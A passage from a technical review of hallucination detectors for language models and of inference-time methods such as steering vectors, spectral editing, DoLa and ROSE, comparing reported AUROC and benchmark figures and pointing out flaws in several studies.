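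Adding a class is easier without training. For VecStat, an engineer computes means and variances from examples of the new class and leaves the other classes' values alone. With a trained network, the engineer must retrain it on examples of both the old and new classes. NormStat makes adding a class easier still because it stores only a mean and a variance per class, and the number of examples needed to estimate the mean does not grow with the length of the feature vector, whereas for VecStat it does.

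### Topic difficulty in place of error

Robustness is a harder problem in error detection, because the label depends on the model's knowledge as well as on the text. Suppose a model answers 1,000 geography questions and gets 900 right, then answers 1,000 questions on case law and gets 300 right. A probe that detects only the topic, and gives every legal answer a higher risk score than every geography answer, will look useful on held-out questions from the same mixture, with an AUROC of 0.81. Within either topic, its AUROC is 0.50, because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

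In MBZUAI's article, Shelmanov objects that hidden states represent what a text is about, so a detector can learn which topics the model handles well instead of how the model behaves when it is unsure. Such a detector is somewhat useful as long as the topics and the model's strengths stay the same, but it gives no sensible score to a topic missing from its training data.

A semantic entropy probe that uses only the question estimates how uncertain the model is likely to be about that question, so it gives every answer the same score. This score can help decide whether the model should answer at all, but it can't help choose between two answers.

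One safeguard is to leave whole topics out of the training data, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Another is to compute the AUROC separately within each topic, or to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Ghasemabadi and Niu collected two answers to each mathematics problem partly to allow this comparison. Ready-made pairs go further, because every question has both a right and a wrong answer, so its difficulty no longer helps the probe. But the wrong answers in these pairs may differ in style from the right ones, and the probe could rely on that difference instead. Lee and colleagues checked only one aspect of style, length, which on its own gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61.

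Artificial labels can introduce the same kind of problem. The detector EigenTrack feeds 22 summary statistics of the hidden states' eigenvalues, updated as the text grows, into a small recurrent network. To train it, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) gave models each passage with two questions, one that belonged to the passage and one unrelated to it. They labeled answers to the first as factual and answers to the second as hallucinated, and used another language model to check consistency. With its best recurrent design, EigenTrack had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on this test. It may have detected hallucination, but a detector that only picked up whether the question matched the passage could also score highly.

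### New tasks and new languages

Evidence from different datasets suggests that many probes depend heavily on their training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues had already found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that detectors built on a model's representations do not carry over to new datasets without adaptation. Lee and colleagues' own probes on Mistral-7B averaged 0.931 on the dataset they were trained for, but 0.703 on other datasets, even after the researchers adapted them with 500 examples from the new data.

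The mean-shift directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.12. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question, the similarity was 0.85. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination leave different signals. But the two halves also share their format and labelling rules, so differences in those features between datasets could produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, an engineer needs to test a probe, and probably refit it, for each new task.

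Kossen and colleagues suggest why their semantic entropy probes did better on new tasks than probes trained on correctness. Whether an answer is true depends partly on facts outside the model, while semantic entropy is a property of the model itself and so may be easier to read consistently from hidden states. If they are right, there is a trade-off, because the labels that generalise better also miss errors the model repeats.

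Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested transfer between languages. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic, kept the 772 questions that survived translation and had six models answer in both languages. They also used HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a small neural network learned to predict the labels from features of the hidden states, attention and token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs, with the training data in the second column:

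| Tested on | Trained on | ALLaM | SILMA | Phi-4-mini | Ministral | Qwen2.5 | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | The same | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | The same | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
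| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HalluScore | The same | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Changing the language lowered AUROC by about 0.12 to 0.14 on average, but the drop varied widely between models. AUROC fell by almost nothing for Phi-4-mini, while for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector did worse than chance in both directions. Alansari and colleagues attribute this variation to training data, since multilingual models seem to represent the two languages more similarly.

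Changing the dataset within Arabic hurt detection less. For four of the six models, a detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA beat one trained on HalluScore when both were tested on HalluScore. Some of that may be chance. The test set has 206 answers, and judging by the published scores, Phi-4-mini got only about nine right, so a few answers could change the detector's AUROC for that model considerably.

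Rescaling also helped the language results. Arabic answers have systematically lower token probabilities than English ones, so the researchers rescaled the features of the training and test sets separately to give both the same distribution. This uses no test labels, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language before the detector can score any of them. A detector that had to score its first Arabic answer without such a batch might do worse.

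Uncertainty quantification heads provide the main evidence for Shelmanov's view that attention transfers better than hidden states. MBZUAI reports that heads trained only on English beat other systems by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. They also beat other supervised methods on every new topic except landmarks. The systems compared also differ in architecture, so attention may not explain all of the improvement.

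In CrossHallu, by contrast, hidden-state features gave the strongest and most consistent results in most settings when the same small network was used for every kind of feature. Attention features were useful for particular models, including SILMA across languages. Alansari and colleagues measured how much the hidden state changes from one selected layer to the next, rather than using the state itself. This removes most of the information about topic, so the result is compatible with Shelmanov's objection, which concerns detectors with direct access to topic information.

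Gnosis gives a partial comparison using raw states. Its hidden-state network did best on trivia, which was in the training data, while its attention network did better on MMLU-Pro, which was not. This agrees with Shelmanov, but the difference on MMLU-Pro was small, and that benchmark also involves longer reasoning, where attention seems more useful anyway. A fairer test would train the same classifier on either raw hidden states or attention maps, with identical labels, and score it only on topics and languages absent from the training data.

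## Controlled tests of hallucination detectors

For many of the results so far, a method's own developers chose the datasets, labels and competing methods. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead each compare many detectors on the same data. In both studies, the best probes trained on labelled answers beat most label-free scores. But their AUROCs for detectors with the same name differ by as much as 0.3, and both studies contain errors that make parts of their rankings unreliable.

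### How the text can give away the label

A benchmark for hallucination detection consists of questions, answers and labels. If the wording of an answer predicts its label, a detector can score well without measuring anything about the model's knowledge.

The most obvious way for this to happen is for the prompt to contain an answer key, which it wouldn't in real use. HaluEval and several other datasets supply a true and a false answer to each question, and some evaluators put both in the prompt, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu call teacher-forcing. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and includes the true answer "Canberra" and then the false answer "Sydney", the hidden states at "Sydney" can reflect a mismatch with "Canberra", even if the model encodes no facts about Australia.

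A difference in style between paired answers can also mislead a probe. A probe that has learned to tell full sentences from single names would fail on a model that writes all its answers in one style.

Answer length causes trouble mainly through unreliable labels. Many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision, $P$) and by the length of the reference (recall, $R$). It then combines the two:

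$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

By a common convention, an answer with $F_1$ below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words with the reference, so $P=1/6$, $R=1$ and $F_1=0.29$, and this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Conversely, if the reference is "20 July 1969", the wrong answer "16 July 1969" shares two of three words, scores 0.67 and counts as correct. Extra words lower $F_1$, so any detector whose risk score rises with answer length will tend to agree with these labels, whether or not it detects errors.

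*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect on label-free scores. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer three sets of questions, and labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the meaning matched the reference. Wrong answers and refusals both counted as hallucinations. These are the average AUROCs over the three sets:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
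|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels but loses on both with the judge's labels. The largest single change was in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower value. The drop is 31% relative to the higher one.

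To find out which labels were better, three people assessed each of 200 answers from Mistral. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L is probably more accurate on ordinary answers than in this sample.

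*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple statistics of answer length, such as the average over several samples, often matched or beat semantic entropy. Length may contain some information, because a model might write more when it is unsure. Still, if a detector can't beat a word count, its test gives no evidence that reading the model's internals is worthwhile.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the detector. Adding five examples of the expected answer format to the prompt raised the AUROC of length-normalised entropy on Llama from 0.617 to 0.759 with the judge's labels. The gap between the two kinds of label also shrank for most scores, probably because the answers became shorter and closer in form to the references.

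### PARALLAX and its text-only control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets of questions with labelled answers, using each dataset's own labels. HaluEval covers general knowledge, MedHallu covers medicine, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a fourth dataset covers legal cases. RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved documents, and HaluBench contains questions from several fields. They ran all 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, but only three probes and one label-free score on eleven other models.

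They also added a control that uses no hidden states or probabilities. It turns each text into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and computes the cosine similarity between two lists. The printed formula compares the false answer with the reference, which gives one number per question. Ranking individual answers requires a number for each, so the control presumably compares each answer with the reference.

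DRIFT is the researchers' own probe. It takes the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth and averages each over the answer's tokens. For every pair of these layers $a$ and $b$, it computes

$$\phi_{ab}=\bigl[\,h^{(b)}-h^{(a)},\ \cos(h^{(a)},h^{(b)}),\ \|h^{(b)}-h^{(a)}\|\,\bigr]$$

Four layers make six pairs. Hidden states in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, so the whole list has $6\times 8{,}194=49{,}164$ numbers, which a regularised logistic regression turns into a probability of hallucination. The table gives AUROCs for the control, DRIFT and nine of the other methods on Llama-3.3-70B:

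| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | None given | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
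| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

SAPLMA, HaMI and activation variance train on correctness labels, as DRIFT does. MIND trains a network on hidden states but uses entropy instead of those labels.

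On HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.96, slightly below the control's 0.98. This comparison is weak evidence that DRIFT relied on wording, because the control has the answer key by design. The control reached 0.89 on the legal questions, while nearly every detector stayed close to 0.50. Even on HaluEval, SAPLMA got only 0.54 from the same text. DRIFT's fall to 0.62 when Llama wrote new answers to the HaluEval questions is better evidence, since the model and the type of probe stayed the same.

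The probes succeeded most clearly on HaluBench. Over the twelve models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879, while SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether ten sampled answers contradict the main one, averaged 0.557. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.669, SAPLMA 0.706 and SelfCheckGPT 0.539. The evidence on the other label-free scores comes from a single model, which is not enough to support the claim that they fail "regardless of architecture".

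DRIFT's layer differences added little. A version that joined the hidden states of three layers averaged 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA. This is expected, because any weighted sum of differences between states is also a weighted sum of the states. Layer depth mattered more. A probe on a single layer reached 0.741 on HaluBench at 20% of the model's depth and 0.898 at 85%. With about 250 labelled examples, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best results on TruthfulQA.

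### Who wrote the answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth and HaluBench as live generation, in which the model answers freely and the answers are labelled afterwards. They don't name the models that wrote the answers, but these are very unlikely to be the twelve they tested. Other researchers published both collections in 2024, before most of the twelve existed, and PARALLAX reports no new labelling by experts. HaluBench also has exactly 250 answers of each kind, which would be unlikely if each model had written its own.

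The tested models therefore almost certainly acted as observers, reading another model's text while a detector scored their hidden states. This puts label-free scores at a disadvantage. Token probabilities then measure how surprising the observer finds an answer, and disagreement among samples measures the observer's uncertainty about the question. Neither measures the uncertainty of the model that made the error. Only DRIFT's 0.62 on HaluEval clearly concerns a model's own answers, so PARALLAX provides little evidence about how well most of these detectors monitor the model that is answering.

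The high figures on HaluBench also depend partly on wording. A diagram in the paper puts the control at about 0.50 on both live corpora, but the results table lists it at 0.77 on HaluBench and gives no value for RAGTruth. A separate check puts DRIFT's lead over the control on HaluBench at 0.144, which is consistent with the 0.77. DRIFT therefore does beat the control on this measure, but by much less than it beats chance.

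### Transfer between corpora, and conflicting figures

The researchers also trained DRIFT on each corpus and tested it on all six, again with Llama-3.3-70B. Each row is a training corpus and each column a test corpus:

| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
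| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |

The thirty results for probes tested on a different corpus average 0.50, so transfer almost always failed. Three of the five probes from other corpora ranked HaluBench's answers largely backwards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite the one clear success, from HaluEval to HaluBench, as evidence that probes transfer between corpora of the same type, but they classify those two corpora as different types.

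The diagonal scores are lower than the main results on every corpus: 0.640 against 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.595 against 0.73 on TruthfulQA and 0.804 against 0.91 on HaluBench. They should match, because in both cases the probe trains and tests on the same corpus. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The transfer tests may have used different data or settings, so their pattern is more informative than the exact values.

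The paper also gives conflicting scores for DRIFT on MedHallu, with 0.890 in a verification table and 0.55 in the main table. It describes ACT as logistic regression on joined hidden states, which also describes the simplified DRIFT, yet ACT got 0.62 on HaluBench and the simplified DRIFT got 0.91. The paper's version of HaloScope is a reconstruction error, although Du's original trains a classifier. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect how the researchers rebuilt a method.

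According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table lists a detector called PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. Most of the range given in the text is compatible with no signal. In 95% of tests, a useless detector would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 on all 500 answers, or between 0.38 and 0.62 on only the held-out fifth. The 0.78 is far above both ranges. If it is correct, the paper is wrong to call RAGTruth unsolved.

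The figures for activation variance are hard to accept. The method samples ten answers to each question, measures how much each entry of the hidden state varies across them, and trains a classifier on the result. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. The researchers attribute this to models repeating popular myths with little variation, which reverses the signal. But a trained classifier should learn the signal's direction from its labels. The split into training and test data is a more likely cause. Both answers to a question would share the same variance, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that has memorized the question will predict the wrong label.

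According to an appendix, all generation used greedy decoding, which raises a further doubt. Ten greedy answers to one question would be identical, so activation variance, EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT would have no differences to measure. EigenScore got 0.50 on four of the six corpora, as a constant score would. It got 0.59 and 0.55 on the other two, which suggests that identical answers aren't the whole explanation, but the paper's results for sampling methods need an independent check.

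### Fresh answers across seventeen datasets

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated part of the test on Llama-3.3-70B. Each model wrote its own answers. The benchmark covers eight question-answering datasets and nine others, which involve retrieved documents, news summaries, mathematics, science problems, code, tool calls and reading in many languages.

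All detectors scored the same answers, and all sampling methods used the same five extra samples per question. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the references and labelled it a hallucination if it matched a known wrong answer or contained invented facts. Li and colleagues dropped cases where the model declined to answer. Using one judge for all tasks makes the labels consistent, but for code, running the program would show more reliably whether it works.

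Detectors that need training used 60% of each dataset and were then tested on a separate 20%. This treatment changes some of them substantially. MIND was designed to train without correctness labels, and semantic entropy probes to predict disagreement among samples, but here Li and colleagues trained both to predict the correctness labels. HaloScope also used those labels to choose its settings. The table shows average AUROCs over the 17 datasets for ten detectors:

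| Detector | Correctness labels used to train it | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | Yes | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | No | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
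| Perplexity | No | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

PRISM reads hidden states after a prompt about truthfulness, and ICR Probe uses a summary of how each layer updates the hidden state. SelfCheckGPT here refers to the version that checks for contradictions, as in PARALLAX.

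Li and colleagues group the detectors by how much access to the model they need and conclude that more access doesn't guarantee better detection. On Qwen3-8B, for example, methods that use hidden states averaged 0.650 and methods that use only probabilities averaged 0.646. But the first group mixes trained probes with label-free scores such as EigenScore. Grouping the methods by whether they use labels gives a clearer pattern. SAPLMA and MIND beat every label-free method on all four models, though ICR Probe's results show that using labels isn't sufficient.

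The benchmark tests four models on eight types of task, giving 32 combinations. A probe trained on correctness labels was the best detector in 24 of them, including every combination involving question answering, retrieved documents, science problems or tool calls. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls. The eight exceptions were three in code, two each in mathematics and multilingual reading, and one in summarisation. On Llama-3.2-3B, P(True) and EigenScore both scored 0.77 on code, compared with 0.73 for SAPLMA, and a sampling score called SAR was best on multilingual reading with 0.80, compared with 0.75 for MIND.

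On RAGTruth's prompts, with answers written by the tested models, SAPLMA reached 0.70 to 0.78 and perplexity 0.62 to 0.74, whereas PARALLAX found nearly every method at chance. This fits the idea that internal signals show more about a model's own text than about text from another source, but it does not prove it, because the labels, models and sample sizes also differed between the studies.

Some of the label-free figures are too favourable. No AUROC in the benchmark's results is below 0.50 because, according to an appendix, the researchers used the test set to choose the direction of each score. A score that ranks answers backwards therefore gets credit as if someone had known in advance to reverse it. In small tests, this also raises the AUROC of useless scores. One test on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, had only 33 answers, and a random score treated this way would average an AUROC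 of nearly 0.6.

Other entries look like mistakes. HaloScope has the same AUROC for two Llama models, to two decimals of a percentage point, on nine of the 17 datasets, which suggests a copying error. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy matches perplexity exactly on 13 datasets. The code uses the probabilities of a single answer when those of the samples are missing, so these two rows are probably the same method under two names.

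The cost measurements separate the methods more sharply than the accuracies do. These are the total times for up to 100 questions with Llama-3.2-3B on an H800 processor:

| Detector | Extra generations per question | Time for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 s |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 s |
| PRISM | 0 | 4.8 s |
| P(True) | 1 | 174 s |
| EigenScore | 5 | 434 s |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 441 s |
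| Semantic entropy | 5 | 444 s |

Sampling methods took almost a hundred times as long as perplexity or SAPLMA. P(True) needs only a one-word verdict, but in this implementation the model wrote 68 tokens on average, which raised its time. The times exclude labelling training data, which is the most laborious part of building a probe.

### The same detectors in both studies

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, so their figures can be put side by side:

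| Detector | PARALLAX | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| PRISM | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The scores of MIND and the semantic entropy probe differ most between the two studies, by 0.30 and 0.26. Only these two methods were trained on correctness labels in one study and on entropy in the other. The studies also used different answers, ready-made in the first and the model's own in the second, but SAPLMA, which was trained on correctness labels in both, changed by only 0.06. The labels therefore probably explain most of the difference, and a ranking that lists detectors only by name leaves them out.

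The ranking of label-free scores is much less stable. *The Illusion of Progress* and Li and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 in the first study and 0.71 in the second, while perplexity scored 0.79 and 0.91, reversing their order. EigenScore scored 0.73 in both. The first study used ten samples and counted refusals as hallucinations. The second used five, excluded refusals and used a different model to compare meanings. Any of these differences could have changed the ranking.

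### Differences that recur

In both comparisons, probes trained on correctness labels from the same task did better than label-free methods, which agrees with the tests by Tan and colleagues on errors that a model repeats. The size of the lead varies greatly. Averaged over the 17 datasets of Li and colleagues, the best probe beat the best label-free method by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model. In PARALLAX, the lead was 0.07 on TruthfulQA and more than 0.2 on HaluBench. The smaller figures are a better guide to monitoring a model's own answers because they come from fresh answers and many kinds of task.

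This advantage depends on having labels from the target task. Li and colleagues trained a new probe for every dataset and didn't test transfer. DRIFT averaged 0.50 on corpora it hadn't trained on. Lee and colleagues also found a large drop in performance between datasets, though their probes stayed well above chance. A label-free score avoids this problem, but it can still rank answers backwards, as CoE-R did with one model.

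Extra samples, by contrast, brought no consistent benefit. Perplexity and P(True) averaged higher than semantic entropy and EigenScore on all four models in the larger benchmark, and perplexity did so with about 1% of the computation. But in *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy beat perplexity on both models, by 0.14 on Mistral. Sampling can still be worth the extra computation on short factual questions, where the results favour it most.

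Neither large comparison included Chain-of-Embedding, the geometric scores NCI and fDBD, the attention-based uncertainty heads, or Gnosis. The evidence for those methods comes mostly from their developers.

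## Changing a model's answers at inference time

A detector can flag a wrong answer but can't correct it, so researchers have tried changing a model's internal signals while it writes to make its answers more truthful. Because the same change can also make right answers wrong, evaluators have to measure both the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces.

### Steering vectors and projections

To compute a steering vector, an engineer collects examples of wanted behaviour, such as claims that a source supports, and of unwanted behaviour, such as unsupported claims. The model reads them all, and the engineer records a hidden state $h(x)$ for each example $x$ at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

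$$v=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal P}h(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal N}h(x)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the wanted set and $\mathcal N$ the unwanted one. Apart from its sign, $v$ is the mean shift that Lee and colleagues used to detect hallucinations. During generation, the engineer adds it to the hidden state of each token $t$:

$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha v$$

The remaining layers then compute the next token from the altered state.

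The strength $\alpha$ must be chosen carefully. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0). With $\alpha=1$, a hidden state of (1, 2) becomes (3, 2). With $\alpha=10$, it becomes (21, 2), more than nine times its original length, and later layers may never have processed anything like it in training. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, show that adding vectors disrupts the otherwise consistent lengths of hidden states. They propose an edit that imitates a rotation, changing a state's direction but keeping its length. Wang, Ma and colleagues, in *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, object to using one strength for every token and adapt the edit to each token.

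Spectral editing of activations (SEA) projects the hidden states instead of adding to them. As *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes it, the method looks for directions in which hidden states vary together with those of truthful examples as much as possible, and with those of untruthful examples as little as possible. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the directions to keep, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the basic operation is

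$$h\leftarrow UU^{\top}h$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that lies outside those directions. If the only direction kept is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). Instead of a strength, the engineer chooses how much of the shared variation to keep, typically above 99%, and how many layers to edit.

### Contrasting two predictions

The language head is normally applied only to the last layer's hidden state, but applying it to an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted there. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA-7B. For words such as "was", the prediction had settled by the middle layers, while for names and dates it kept changing until the last few. They inferred that the later layers add factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises late should get more weight.

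At each step, DoLa compares the final layer's distribution $q_N$ with those of several candidate layers. It picks the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from $q_N$, by a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence, and computes

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}\log q_N(x)-\log q_M(x) & \text{if } q_N(x)\ge\beta\,\max_w q_N(w)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A softmax over $F$ gives the new probabilities. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Washington State, and the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, while an early layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 4, so the softmax gives "Olympia" a probability of 0.8. Without the threshold $\beta$, usually 0.1, a nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100 and become more probable than either city.

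ROSE, another contrastive method, uses a prompt to produce the second prediction. The model runs twice at each step, once with a prompt that encourages good answers and once with a reverse prompt that encourages bad ones. The decoder then subtracts a share $\lambda$ of the second set of logits from the first:

$$\tilde f_c=f_c-\lambda f_c^{\text{reverse}}$$

If a true and a false token have logits of 3 and 3.5 with the good prompt and 1 and 4 with the reverse prompt, then subtracting $\lambda=0.5$ times the reverse-prompt logits gives 2.5 and 1.5, and the true token scores higher. ROSE needs the output logits but no hidden states, so comparing other methods with it helps show whether using hidden states is worth the extra effort.

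### Four models, eight methods

Si and colleagues tested eight training-free methods on chat- or instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The methods included four kinds of prompt, contrastive activation addition (CAA, which adds a steering vector), SEA, DoLa and ROSE. CAA and SEA each came in two versions with different aims. CAA-H and SEA-T are meant for truthfulness, although the paper also describes the CAA-H vector as targeting sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

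They measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. For the measure called MC1, the model gets a question right if it assigns its highest probability to the one true answer on the list. The table shows the share of questions each model got right:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.487 | 0.315 | 0.307 | 0.411 |
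| Llama 2's default system prompt | 0.504 | 0.323 | 0.361 | 0.433 |
| CAA-H | 0.476 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.443 |
| SEA-T | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.306 | 0.409 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 0.487 | 0.313 | 0.310 | 0.382 |
| ROSE | 0.561 | 0.348 | 0.448 | 0.531 |

In the paper's table, ROSE, an output-level method, raised MC1 on all four models, by 0.09 on average. CAA and SEA, which edit a model's internals, lowered it in 10 of 16 cases, counting both versions of each method on all four models. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that editing internals is the better choice for improving truthfulness and that output-level methods bring modest gains.

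A fairer comparison would leave out the versions with other aims. CAA-H then raised MC1 on three models and SEA-T on one. Their results were better on MC2, the share of probability given to all the true answers on the list, which rose in seven of these eight cases, though by less than 0.005 in three of those seven. Even so, CAA-H raised MC1 by an average of only 0.017, or about 14 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, while the system prompt, which anyone can paste into a chat window, raised it by 0.025.

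### Side effects

To measure general usefulness, Si and colleagues had another language model grade open-ended answers from 1 to 10. These are the grades on MT-Bench, a set of varied requests:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.18 | 6.96 | 7.50 | 8.95 |
| Llama 2's default system prompt | 7.84 | 5.88 | 7.85 | 8.94 |
| CAA-H | 1.74 | 3.36 | 4.83 | 6.40 |
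| SEA-T | 7.90 | 6.63 | 7.45 | 1.00 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 8.18 | 6.75 | 7.90 | 8.80 |
| ROSE | 7.16 | 6.68 | 7.81 | 8.29 |

SEA-T reduced the 70B model to the lowest possible grade. The model's answers averaged about 500 tokens, apparently the length limit, compared with 319 before, so it was probably failing to end them. Yet its MC1 fell by only 0.002, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by 0.021. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to assign probabilities to existing answers, but when it writes freely, it has to continue from its own damaged text, and small errors can build up. Multiple-choice scores alone can therefore fail to show that a model has become useless for writing answers.

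The bias version of SEA is another example. It raised the 70B model's MMLU accuracy from 0.638 to 0.722 while its MT-Bench grade fell to 1.81. (The paper's statement that only DoLa can improve MMLU is therefore also wrong.)

ROSE shows the opposite pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised MC1 from 0.307 to 0.448, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.454 to 0.285, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The model's MT-Bench grade rose slightly, though, so it hadn't lost its general abilities. The prompts are a likely cause of the MMLU drop, since the default system prompt alone lowered accuracy to 0.284. On both 7B models, MMLU accuracy with that prompt was also within 0.003 of ROSE's. On the 70B model, however, accuracy was lower with ROSE (0.488) than with the prompt alone (0.557).

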